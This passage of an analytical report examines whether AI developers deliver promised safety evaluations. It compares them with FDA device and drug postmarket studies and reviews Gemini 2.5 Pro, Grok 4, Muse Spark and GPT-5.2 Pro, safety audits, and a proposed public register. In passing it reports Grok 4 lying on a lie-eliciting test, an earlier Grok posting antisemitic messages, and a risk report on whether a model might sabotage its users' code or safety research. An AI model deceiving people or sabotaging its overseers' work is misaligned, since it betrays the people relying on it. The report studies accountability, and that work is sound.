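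A more serious difficulty is that 73% of the orders came from two safety scares. In 2011 the FDA ordered 176 studies of orthopaedic devices after reports that metal-on-metal hip implants could shed particles that damage bone and tissue. On 3 January 2012 it ordered another 109 for surgical mesh, which surgeons had been implanting through the vagina to treat pelvic disorders and which had caused severe pain in some patients. A scare can both prompt the FDA to order a study and ruin the market for the device, so it is unsurprising that many of these devices disappeared. AI developers, by contrast, mostly replace models because they have built better ones.

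A manufacturer might also stop selling a device to avoid the cost of the study. GAO's figures don't show whether a manufacturer left for this reason or because surgeons had stopped buying the device. The rules limit the benefit of leaving, because the obligation is only suspended while the device is off the market. The FDA keeps a record of it, and the manufacturer has to do the study if it starts selling the device again.

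For AI, the postapproval studies are probably the better guide. The FDA orders them at approval without waiting for a safety scare, just as a developer promises a deferred evaluation at release. Only 26 of the 313 had become inactive. The FDA ended 14 because the manufacturer had withdrawn its application or moved a rare-disease device to the standard approval route. Another 3 had been replaced by new studies, and 9 were listed as "other". So at most 23 studies, or 7%, had ended because the product or question was gone. That share could have grown later, since most of the studies were still running after three years on average. But it suggests that routine device studies seldom disappeared early, even though manufacturers kept bringing out new versions.

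Implanted devices also differ from AI models because patients keep them after sales end. Surgical mesh is permanent, so a woman who received it in 2010 still has it if the manufacturer leaves the market in 2012. Stopping sales protects future patients but does little for existing ones, who may need to know for decades how often the mesh causes problems. Most users of a retired AI model have to switch to another one. Dropping a study because a product is no longer sold is therefore harder to defend for an implant than for a model that is no longer used.

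### Redesigned devices and old evidence

Manufacturers often don't need new clinical evidence when they change a device. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) covers 139 studies of how devices reach the market and what happens to them there. In the studies of devices that doctors use on the skin, manufacturers had increasingly made minor changes and obtained approval through supplements to the original application, with no clinical data. Supplements were associated with a 30% higher risk of recall. That doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, because a popular device may go through more revisions and also attract more complaints.

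Most new devices reach the US market by an even easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may itself have been cleared in the same way. Researchers who traced these claims for surgical and vaginal meshes found that each mesh relied on a line of earlier ones. About 94% of the surveillance orders GAO counted were for devices that came through this route or a related one. So when the FDA ordered the mesh studies, it was asking manufacturers for clinical evidence that they had never had to provide for many of the products.

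A new version of a medical device may have reached the market on the basis of the old one, in which case an unfinished study of the old version leaves a gap in the evidence for both. A manufacturer therefore cannot always justify dropping that study on the grounds that regulators will examine the new version. This weakens a comparison with device manufacturers that might otherwise favour AI developers.

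### How late the results arrive

*Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) followed 204 studies of 28 devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011. Three-quarters of the devices were implants. The FDA required some of the studies, but manufacturers and independent researchers had started most of them voluntarily.

By January 2020, researchers had completed 113 of the 204 studies, or 55%. Another 38 were ongoing, and 53 had been stopped or had an unknown status. Final results were available for only 75. Those results took a median of 5.1 years from the start of the study, and the true delay is longer because the median leaves out every study that had not reported. Studies with an unknown status may not have been abandoned, since some studies that looked inactive in 2014 were later completed.

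Sponsors had completed 25 of the 33 device studies that the FDA required (76%), compared with 88 of the other 171 (51%). For drugs, by contrast, companies did better on the voluntary studies. But companies had promised the FDA in writing that they would do those studies, and owed it a report every year, whereas nobody was obliged to do many of the other device studies. Having to report to somebody may therefore matter more than legal compulsion, which would be consistent with both sets of figures. This is only a suggestion, because the kinds of study differ so much between the groups.

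The late results were often worth having. Rathi and colleagues found published final results for 33 studies that compared a device with another treatment. Of the 22 designed to show that the device was better, 12 failed to do so, including 2 that found it was worse. Four of the 33 summaries raised safety concerns. In one study, researchers stopped testing a device for brain aneurysms because so many patients had died or been left dependent on care. A 4 in 33 chance of finding a safety concern justifies considerable expense. However, the published studies may not be typical, and Rathi and colleagues did not record whether a newer version had replaced each device by the time its results came out.

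### How an outsider can spot a missing drug study

A drug company that misses the deadline for a promised study can't escape the obligation by revising the drug. The FDA gives every drug an application number and every promised study its own number under that application. If the company later gets approval to change the product, the change receives a supplement number under the same application.

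The FDA updates its public register of these studies every quarter. Each entry gives a description of the study, its status, the date the company's next yearly report is due and the date the FDA received the last one. Once the planned start date has passed, the status should change from "pending" to "delayed". If the company's report doesn't explain the delay, the FDA notes this in the register. In most cases the FDA measures delay against the original schedule, even when it has since agreed to a later date, so renegotiating usually doesn't make a late study count as on time. The study stays on the list of open obligations until the FDA writes to the company to close it.

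In the year to September 2024, companies owed the FDA 750 yearly reports, and 101 never arrived. The FDA could count the missing reports because it knew when each one was due. When an AI developer makes a promise in a blog post, an outsider usually has to remember it or happen to ask about it to learn whether it was kept.

The register's accuracy depends on how well people maintain it. Before the FDA hired a contractor to check the studies open in 2007, it listed 63% of them as pending. The contractor found that only 14% were pending and that companies had already sent final reports for about half. The FDA had therefore made companies look much worse than they were. There were also errors in the other direction. The contractor found 30 studies missing from the database and could not determine the status of 39.

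Closed studies are also hard for the public to trace. The FDA removes an entry within a year of closing it, so anyone looking into why a company never did a study from 2015 may need an old copy of the register in 2026, and even that would not give the FDA's reasons for excusing the company. The yearly totals stay online but are slow to appear. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026), the notice announcing the figures for September 2024, came out on 24 April 2026, almost nineteen months later.

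This work is harder in Europe, where fewer records are public. Damkjær and colleagues reviewed 139 device studies, of which 97 dealt only with the FDA and 16 only with the European Union. They attribute the imbalance to restricted access to European data. European manufacturers submit high-risk devices to private certification bodies, one of which refused to share clinical data with researchers because it considered the data commercially sensitive. A 2017 regulation promised a public database with a unique identification number and a summary of safety and performance for each high-risk device, but the full database was still not ready in June 2024.

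## Promised AI evaluations, case by case

Most public knowledge of promised AI evaluations comes from cases that journalists, campaigners or researchers happened to write about. In none of those cases is a developer known to have explicitly promised an evaluation and then dropped it because a newer model had replaced the one to be evaluated. Developers have published several reports weeks after a model's release, usually while the model was still current, and have skipped other reports that they never promised.

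The table covers six reports. "General pledge" means the developer had signed an industry-wide commitment to publish safety information, either at the White House in 2023 or the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, but is not known to have promised anything about the specific model.

| Report | Promise | Model available | Report appeared | Newest version by then | Who noticed the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
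| OpenAI: system card for deep research | General pledge | February 2025 | 22 days later | No replacement known | Journalists | Late, while current |
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Forthcoming", no date | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The March version | Journalists, policy experts | Late, while current |
| Google: technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | To come with the final version | 25 March 2025 | Late June 2025 | Still Gemini 2.5 Pro, but three updates later | Journalists, UK lawmakers | Late, while current |
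| Anthropic: sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 | No dated promise known | 22 May 2025 | Late October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Nobody known | After a successor, but no known deadline |
| xAI: model card for Grok 4 | General pledge | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | A software developer, journalists, a researcher at a rival company | Late, while current |
| Meta: safety report on Muse Spark | Named on release day, apparently as still to come | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody known | Late, while current |

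"Late" is debatable in every row, because no developer had named a date. The table mostly counts from release day, as the critics did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. A week later, the company told Fortune that a report was on its way. The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not yet published one because the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests and would describe them in a model card at the production launch. Although Google still called the model experimental, it had by then rolled it out to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

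The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, and both found little in it about safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations that he considered. Google might not have finished its tests before release, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Google said it had finished them, but the card did not contain enough information to check this.

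On 28 April, 34 days after the model became available, Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with details of specific evaluations. The company concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking.

Google had also promised to publish a more detailed technical report once it made the final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro "model family" fully available. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, a longer report appeared in late June, months after the release of the full version. But Google's API change log dates the stable version to 17 June. If the change log is right, the report came out within two weeks of the stable release, which was roughly on time by Google's terms but three months late for people who had used the model since March.

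Google updated the model several times during those three months:

- On 4 April it added a paid preview, which was essentially the same model as the free experimental version.
- On 6 May it released a new preview that was better at writing code.
- On 5 June it released another.
- On 17 June it released the stable version.
- On 26 June it shut down the original experimental version and redirected the March and May previews to the stable one.

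Both April documents therefore came out while the March version was still the newest, although the 17-page one preceded the first replacement by only eight days. The technical report came after three replacements. Depending on the exact day it came out, Google may already have shut down the version the public first used. The table still lists the model as current at that point because Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its name and remained Google's newest Pro model until November. If each preview counted as a successor, the outcome would be "late, after a successor".

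When Google released the May preview on 6 May, it pointed the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to the new model. The date in that name makes it look like a fixed snapshot, so even a careful researcher who used it in mid-May to check the April card would have tested the wrong version.

#### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety pledges. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories called the late publication a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

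Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But TIME established that Google had given AISI access only after the public release on 25 March, so AISI's findings could not have affected the decision to release the model. They could have influenced the May and June updates, though nobody has said publicly whether they did.

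PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of one commitment, by publishing late, but of explicitly violating another. In the first, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the second, they agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, "if at all". Neither passage sets a deadline for publishing.

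If Google's internal tests did precede the release, it has a reasonable defence on the first commitment. Its defence on the second is weaker. Fortune asked in April whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It confirmed AISI's involvement in August, five months after release and shortly before a critical letter came out. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. These demands suggest that the Seoul pledges were loose enough to leave both points open.

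#### A promise that might never fall due

A Google spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company would release its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this could leave out specialised variants, such as a version tuned for cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

Another risk of tying a report to a model's final version is that this version may never arrive. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025. According to Google's change log, it shut the preview down on 9 March 2026, after 111 days, and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, another preview. The log lists no stable version of Gemini 3 Pro. This is not a lapse, because Google is not known to have deferred any report on Gemini 3 Pro in this way. But if Google had promised a report with the stable version, the report would never have come due,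 and Google could have left it unpublished without breaking its word.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes Musk claiming that the model was at doctoral level in everything. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out almost at once that Grok 4 had no model card, in a post on his weblog (2025) about that episode.

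A week later, Fortune asked xAI whether a card existed and whether the company would release it, but xAI did not respond, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". xAI had never joined the White House pledge, and its only known promise was the general one it made by signing the Seoul commitments.

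The card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as xAI's first model card. Users would have had good reason to want some of its findings sooner. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) identifies the model's expert-level knowledge of biology as the area of highest concern. On the text-only part of a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer app, compared with about 22% for human experts. It lied in 43% of its answers to a set of questions designed to elicit lies.

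The card also shows how a late report can miss the period people were worried about. xAI tested the versions "now available" to customers in August. In July it had already changed the instructions it adds to each conversation, after users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to the card, those instructions account for much of the model's reluctance to answer harmful requests. The near-zero rate of harmful answers may therefore be accurate for August but weak evidence of how the model behaved on 9 July.

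A newer model cannot explain xAI's delay. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, covers a cheaper, faster model whose dangerous capabilities xAI rated below Grok 4's. The real successor was Grok 4.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, almost three months after the Grok 4 card. If anything, the later releases are evidence that xAI's reporting improved. xAI said it had evaluated Grok 4 Fast before releasing it, and while the Grok 4 card has seven pages of text, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, has about forty.

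### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report is the only report in the table that clearly came out after a successor model. It assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 would work against the people using it, for instance by hiding flaws in code or tampering with safety research. Anthropic published it in late October 2025, about five months after releasing the model and twelve weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.1.

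Anthropic described this report as a pilot and does not appear to have announced a deadline for it, so calling it late would be unfair. The report is evidence that a developer can finish a long safety analysis of a model it has already replaced, even when journalists are not asking for it. The analysis was still of some use to customers because Anthropic kept serving Opus 4 until June 2026.

### Promises made in 2026

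The closest case to a promised evaluation in 2026 is that of Muse Spark, which returned Meta to the frontier after Llama 4 was poorly received. Fortune (2026) reported its release on 8 April. On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced an updated safety framework and a "Safety & Preparedness Report" on the model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 20 days later.

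It is not certain that Meta deferred the report. According to a short allmind.ai summary of Meta's post, also titled *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta said it "will issue" the report, but the summary is a weak source. The date on the report could also be the date of a revision. If Meta released the model first and the report 20 days later, it kept its promise well before the next version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, three months after the original release.

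No comparable promise from 2026 by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known, though one may exist in a footnote or an interview. Developers may also have become less inclined to make such promises after the criticism of 2025, either because they now publish evaluations on release day or because they want to avoid missing a deadline.

### Missing evaluations that nobody promised

Some of the best-known gaps in safety reporting were not deferred evaluations. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a safety report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering and beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

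This closely resembles the argument that testing a successor makes it unnecessary to test the older model, except that OpenAI cited its better models as a reason for not promising a report on GPT-4.1, rather than for dropping one it had promised. The argument has the same weakness here, since a less capable model can be worse at refusing harmful requests. Kahn and Nolan add that without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed OpenAI's threshold for concern. OpenAI had advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below that threshold.

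#### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI sells some of its models in a more expensive "Pro" version, which takes longer and does better on hard tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and neither had its own system card. The card OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covers only the standard reasoning version, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author explain that they found a gap in OpenAI's published results by accident. They were running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, as part of an evaluation of another company's model. Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping them, ran the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. The scores were surprisingly high. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools reached 78.3%, about the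 same as Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for official results to compare with theirs, they found none from OpenAI for the Pro version.

By then GPT-5.2 Pro was no longer the strongest model. The researchers thought Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first to outclass it. Their median guess was that for about two months GPT-5.2 Pro had been the world's best model at biology tasks with dangerous uses, and that hardly anybody had asked about its safety tests. This resembles the worry about deferred evaluations because the gap came to light only after the model had lost its lead, but it differs in that OpenAI had not promised a report.

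Readers of the post soon objected that a Pro version is probably not a separate model. On this view, it runs the standard model several times on the same question and picks the best answer. OpenAI's reasoning would then be that a safety evaluation of the standard model already covers the Pro version. Customers can do roughly the same thing by asking the standard model a question many times, so its evaluators should have accounted for that.

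The researchers accepted much of this and added a prominent correction. They wrote that Pro versions are "probably just fancy scaffolding", that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, and that others had noticed it first. They also conceded that "system" would have been a better word than "model" for what worried them. But they kept their recommendations because a system that uses more computation can do things the model alone cannot.

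They have a point. Suppose a model completes a difficult laboratory plan on 20% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts and something reliably picks out a good one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. In practice, the attempts are not independent and the selection is imperfect, so the gain is smaller. But the same weights can clearly produce systems with quite different abilities. The question is whether evaluators gave the standard version a comparable number of attempts.

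OpenAI has treated this as an open question. It ran its biological evaluations on GPT-5 Pro as well, explaining in the GPT-5 system card that extra parallel computation can improve performance and that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was already near its "High" threshold for biology. It may have privately done the same for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and the co-author said they had no inside knowledge but would bet significant money that OpenAI had not run tests on GPT-5.4 Pro as thorough as those in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI screens requests for dangerous material.

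Other developers have handled the same situation differently. Muse Spark has a mode called Contemplating, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta's separate report on it, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, found that the mode may amplify existing capabilities but brings no new kind of risk. This partly supports OpenAI's position, although Meta based its conclusion on measurements. Some users may have had the mode before the report, since systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a rather weak source, describes a gradual rollout that began in April. xAI took a middle course with Grok 4.20, which can run as one agent or as several. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers both modes, but the company evaluated the single agent unless otherwise specified in the card.

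### Has any developer dropped a promise because of a new model?

There is no known case in which a company broke a public promise about a particular model and evidence shows that a newer model was the reason. Google kept its promise about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had made no promise about GPT-4.1, though it cited better models as its reason for not reporting on it.

This is mild evidence that such lapses are uncommon, at least for prominent models. It also roughly fits the delays in the table. The first reports on deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Muse Spark came between 20 and 42 days after release. Developers usually take longer than that to replace a flagship model, so a report that is a few weeks late will normally still come out before the model is replaced.

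The cases are therefore a poor test of the most plausible form of the worry. Producing a model card mostly means writing up results that the developer already has, or claims to have. The promises most likely to lapse are those for slow tests, such as studies with human participants, and none of the known promises was for a test of that kind. Developers may finish such studies before release, do them without announcing them, or not do them at all. Outsiders cannot tell which from the public record, and they would notice a missing study only if the developer had announced it in advance.

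### Why these cases do not give a rate

A report gets into this table only if somebody notices that it was missing or late, so the table can't show whether developers eventually deliver every report. The chance of somebody noticing varies a lot. Fortune asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro within about a week because it was arguably the best model in the world. A missing test for a small model, or a single test missing from a 200-page system card, would attract much less attention.

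Late reports are also easier to find than lapsed ones, because a lapsed evaluation leaves no published document. When a developer publishes a model card late, anyone can compare its date with the model's release date.

How much the absence of known lapses tells us depends on how likely people are to notice one. If there have been *n* lapses, and somebody notices each with probability *q*, the chance that the public knows of none is:

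P(none known) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten lapses and an even chance of noticing each, that chance is about 0.1%, so the silence would be strong evidence that there haven't been ten. If somebody notices only one lapse in ten, the chance rises to 35%, and the silence means very little. (The formula assumes that people notice each lapse independently. In practice one curious journalist might find several at once.)

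In the known cases, *q* seems to vary widely. Willison noticed the missing card for Grok 4 within a day or so. Few people remarked on the missing card for GPT-5.2 Pro for about three months, although people had pointed out the same gap in earlier Pro models. People can also miss a report's release. On 29 August 2025, TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report on Grok 4, nine days after the date on the model card.

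## Whether anyone keeps count of promised evaluations

The two most detailed recent audits of AI developers have no indicator for evaluations promised for later. A reader can't learn from either one which evaluations a developer still owes, when they are due or what happened to earlier promises. Audits should be more dependable than journalism for tracking this, because auditors apply the same criteria to every developer and publish the results, while journalists notice missing reports partly by luck.

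### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's own policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and ignored other documents such as system cards. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management and had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

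The criterion closest to deferred evaluations is evaluation frequency. A framework gets full marks if it schedules repeat evaluations, both after a fixed time and after a given increase in the computing power used for training, and justifies that schedule.

| Score for evaluation frequency | Developers |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic |
| 90% | Naver |
| 75% | Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind |
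| 0% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere |

A score of 0% means that the framework contains no schedule; the company may still test its models often. OpenAI got the highest mark, 90%, for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities during tests. Under the study's weights, the schedule criterion makes up 1.25% of the overall score, so OpenAI finished only one point behind Anthropic despite having no schedule.

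Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its models every three months, or when their performance increases sixfold, so a reader could work out roughly when the next evaluation is due. But Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of the framework, so Naver would keep its 90% rating even if it never ran another test. The researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and give the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card. xAI published the card six weeks later, which they don't mention there.

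Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's 100% applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was sensible or weakened a commitment without good reason.

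### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents such as system cards. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas.

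One of the 37 indicators concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which are systematic pre-release tests for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Reviewers weigh it alongside five other indicators as they see fit and give the six a single grade for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four companies failed. An outsider can't tell from these grades whether a missing evaluation lowered a company's grade, or by how much.

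The institute says this part of the index covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". This is a sensible way to judge current practice, because a company gets no credit for tests it only intends to run. But it also makes a company that dropped a promised test look the same as one that never promised it.

The evidence sheets contain hints of unfinished work. The sheet on Gemini 3.1 Pro lists "preliminary results" from a Panoplia Laboratories trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work, and cites Google's documents on both that model and Gemini 3 Pro. Final results usually follow preliminary ones, and a study with human participants is slow enough that a new model could come out before it finishes. The institute reports that no company ran such a trial on the flagship models in the index, so this one may have used an earlier model. The sheet doesn't show whether Google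 promised to publish final results, or by when.

Late reports are just as hard to spot. In its sheet for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute cites Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro without noting that the report came out three months after the model's public release. It also says that xAI ran its final safety tests on the version of Grok 4 that it released. That may be true of the weights, but the model card covers Grok 4 as it was in August 2025, after xAI had changed the model's instructions.

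Both audits rely on developers' own documents. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety and publish too little for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were. If that is right, an auditor who confirmed that a promised report had been published still would not know whether it settled the safety question.

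### Models that come and go between editions

The institute scores one flagship model per company in each edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) dates the previous edition to 2 December 2025, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* gives 8 November as that edition's evidence cutoff. The next edition's cutoff was 207 days after that. Between the two cutoffs, the three leading developers released and replaced six flagship models.

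| Model | Released | Successor released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 (13 November in the API) | 11 December 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 |

None of these models has its own column in either edition. Suppose OpenAI had promised, when it released GPT-5.2, to publish a trial with human participants by 31 March 2026, and had then dropped the trial without saying so. OpenAI is not known to have made any such promise. The institute finished collecting evidence for one edition in November, before the promise would have been made. By June, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 twice, and the institute's staff were reading the system card for GPT-5.5. They would have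 had little reason to look for a trial of GPT-5.2.

Some of the models the institute did score were already out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six days before the evidence cutoff, but the index covers Opus 4.7. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the index came out. Some delay is unavoidable because reviewers need time to read long system cards. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes the same difficulty with the International AI Safety Report.

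Publishing the index more often would only partly help. A monthly edition would have covered GPT-5.2, but reviewers would still have graded the tests OpenAI had published, not the one it had promised. To catch the missing test, somebody would have had to record the promise in December and check in April whether OpenAI had kept it.

### Disclosure scores and voluntary pledges

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. Its first two editions, from October 2023 and May 2024, came out before any of the late reports described earlier, the first of which dates from February 2025. A disclosure score also can't distinguish late tests from abandoned ones, because a developer gets no credit for an unpublished result in either case.

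The Seoul commitments have been easier to check in at least one respect. The list of signatories is public and every company on it promised to publish a safety framework, so outsiders could count those that had not done so. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The Future of Life Institute also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, which it defines as adherence to the pledges to develop safety frameworks. Its reviewers were lenient toward four companies with no published framework, giving them some credit for signing safety commitments. Two of the four, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had promised a framework in Seoul.

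Reports on individual models are much harder to score because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for them, so an auditor can say that a report is missing but not that it is overdue.

### Who does notice

Journalists, campaigners and politicians have caught several late reports, sometimes within days. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are the clearest examples.

Auditors also notice when a company weakens a prominent promise. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, a finding Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, those pledges were in well-known policy documents, and anyone could compare the old version with the new one. A promise in a launch announcement to run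 one test is much easier to miss. It is therefore too strong to say that lapses in general go unnoticed, although small ones may.

Some projects come closer to keeping count. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, which scores companies' safety practices, and AISafetyClaims.org, which tracks the companies' claims about their models' safety. But a tracker that depends on one person can fall behind. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025. OpenAI has replaced its flagship six times since then (with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

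METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a dated list of its finished model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol under 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI previewed it, and Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September, the day Anthropic released it. Outside evaluators can evidently publish on time when they get access early enough. But because the list covers only finished evaluations, readers can't use it to tell which promised ones were never delivered.

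None of these projects is a register of promised evaluations, nor is any other project the institute describes as related work. A regulator or developer may keep such a list privately, but that would not help the public check.

### What a register would need

A useful register could be quite simple. The table shows the minimum it would need, with an entry for the technical report Google promised on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

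| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact copy of the model that the promise covers | The experimental version of 25 March 2025 |
| Test promised | The particular test or report | A detailed technical report |
| Due date | A calendar date, or an event and a date to check again | Release of the final version; check monthly |
| Status | Open, delivered, withdrawn, excused or lapsed | Delivered in late June 2025 |
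| Reason for closure | What ended the promise, and who decided | Google published the report |

"Withdrawn" needs to be separate from "excused" because a developer that made a promise only to the public can't excuse itself. The register should also link to an archived copy of the original promise, in case the developer edits or deletes the page. It should keep closed entries permanently, unlike the FDA's register, which removes them within a year.

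The snapshot will often be the hardest field to fill in, because developers tend to make promises about a named version, not a particular copy. Developers can also change a model without announcing it, which is the subject of Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard. If the developer won't identify the snapshot, whoever keeps the register should record that instead of guessing.

If a promise has no date, the keeper of the register could use a default deadline of one month after release. A deadline on release day might encourage evaluators to rush their tests. A month would give them some time and, at the recent pace of releases, would usually end before a successor came out. For tests that need longer, the developer could name a later date.

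The reason for closure would be the most useful field for finding out whether new models cause promised evaluations to lapse, since it would show how often developers withdrew a promise because of a successor model.

The work would be manageable, since OpenAI and Anthropic together replaced a flagship less than once a month on average between May 2025 and September 2026, though smaller models and other developers would add to the reading. The institute could do part of the job by adding a question to its survey about what each company has promised and delivered since the last edition. The survey has already led OpenAI to disclose that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". But companies can decline to answer, as xAI did in 2026.

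A register might also discourage developers from making promises, since a company that promises nothing can't be listed as late. To counter this, the keeper could also list important tests that were missing at release even if nobody had promised them, such as those for GPT-5.2 Pro. That would make the register more useful but easier to dispute, because somebody would have to decide which tests a model should have had.

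## Whether a test of one version holds for the next

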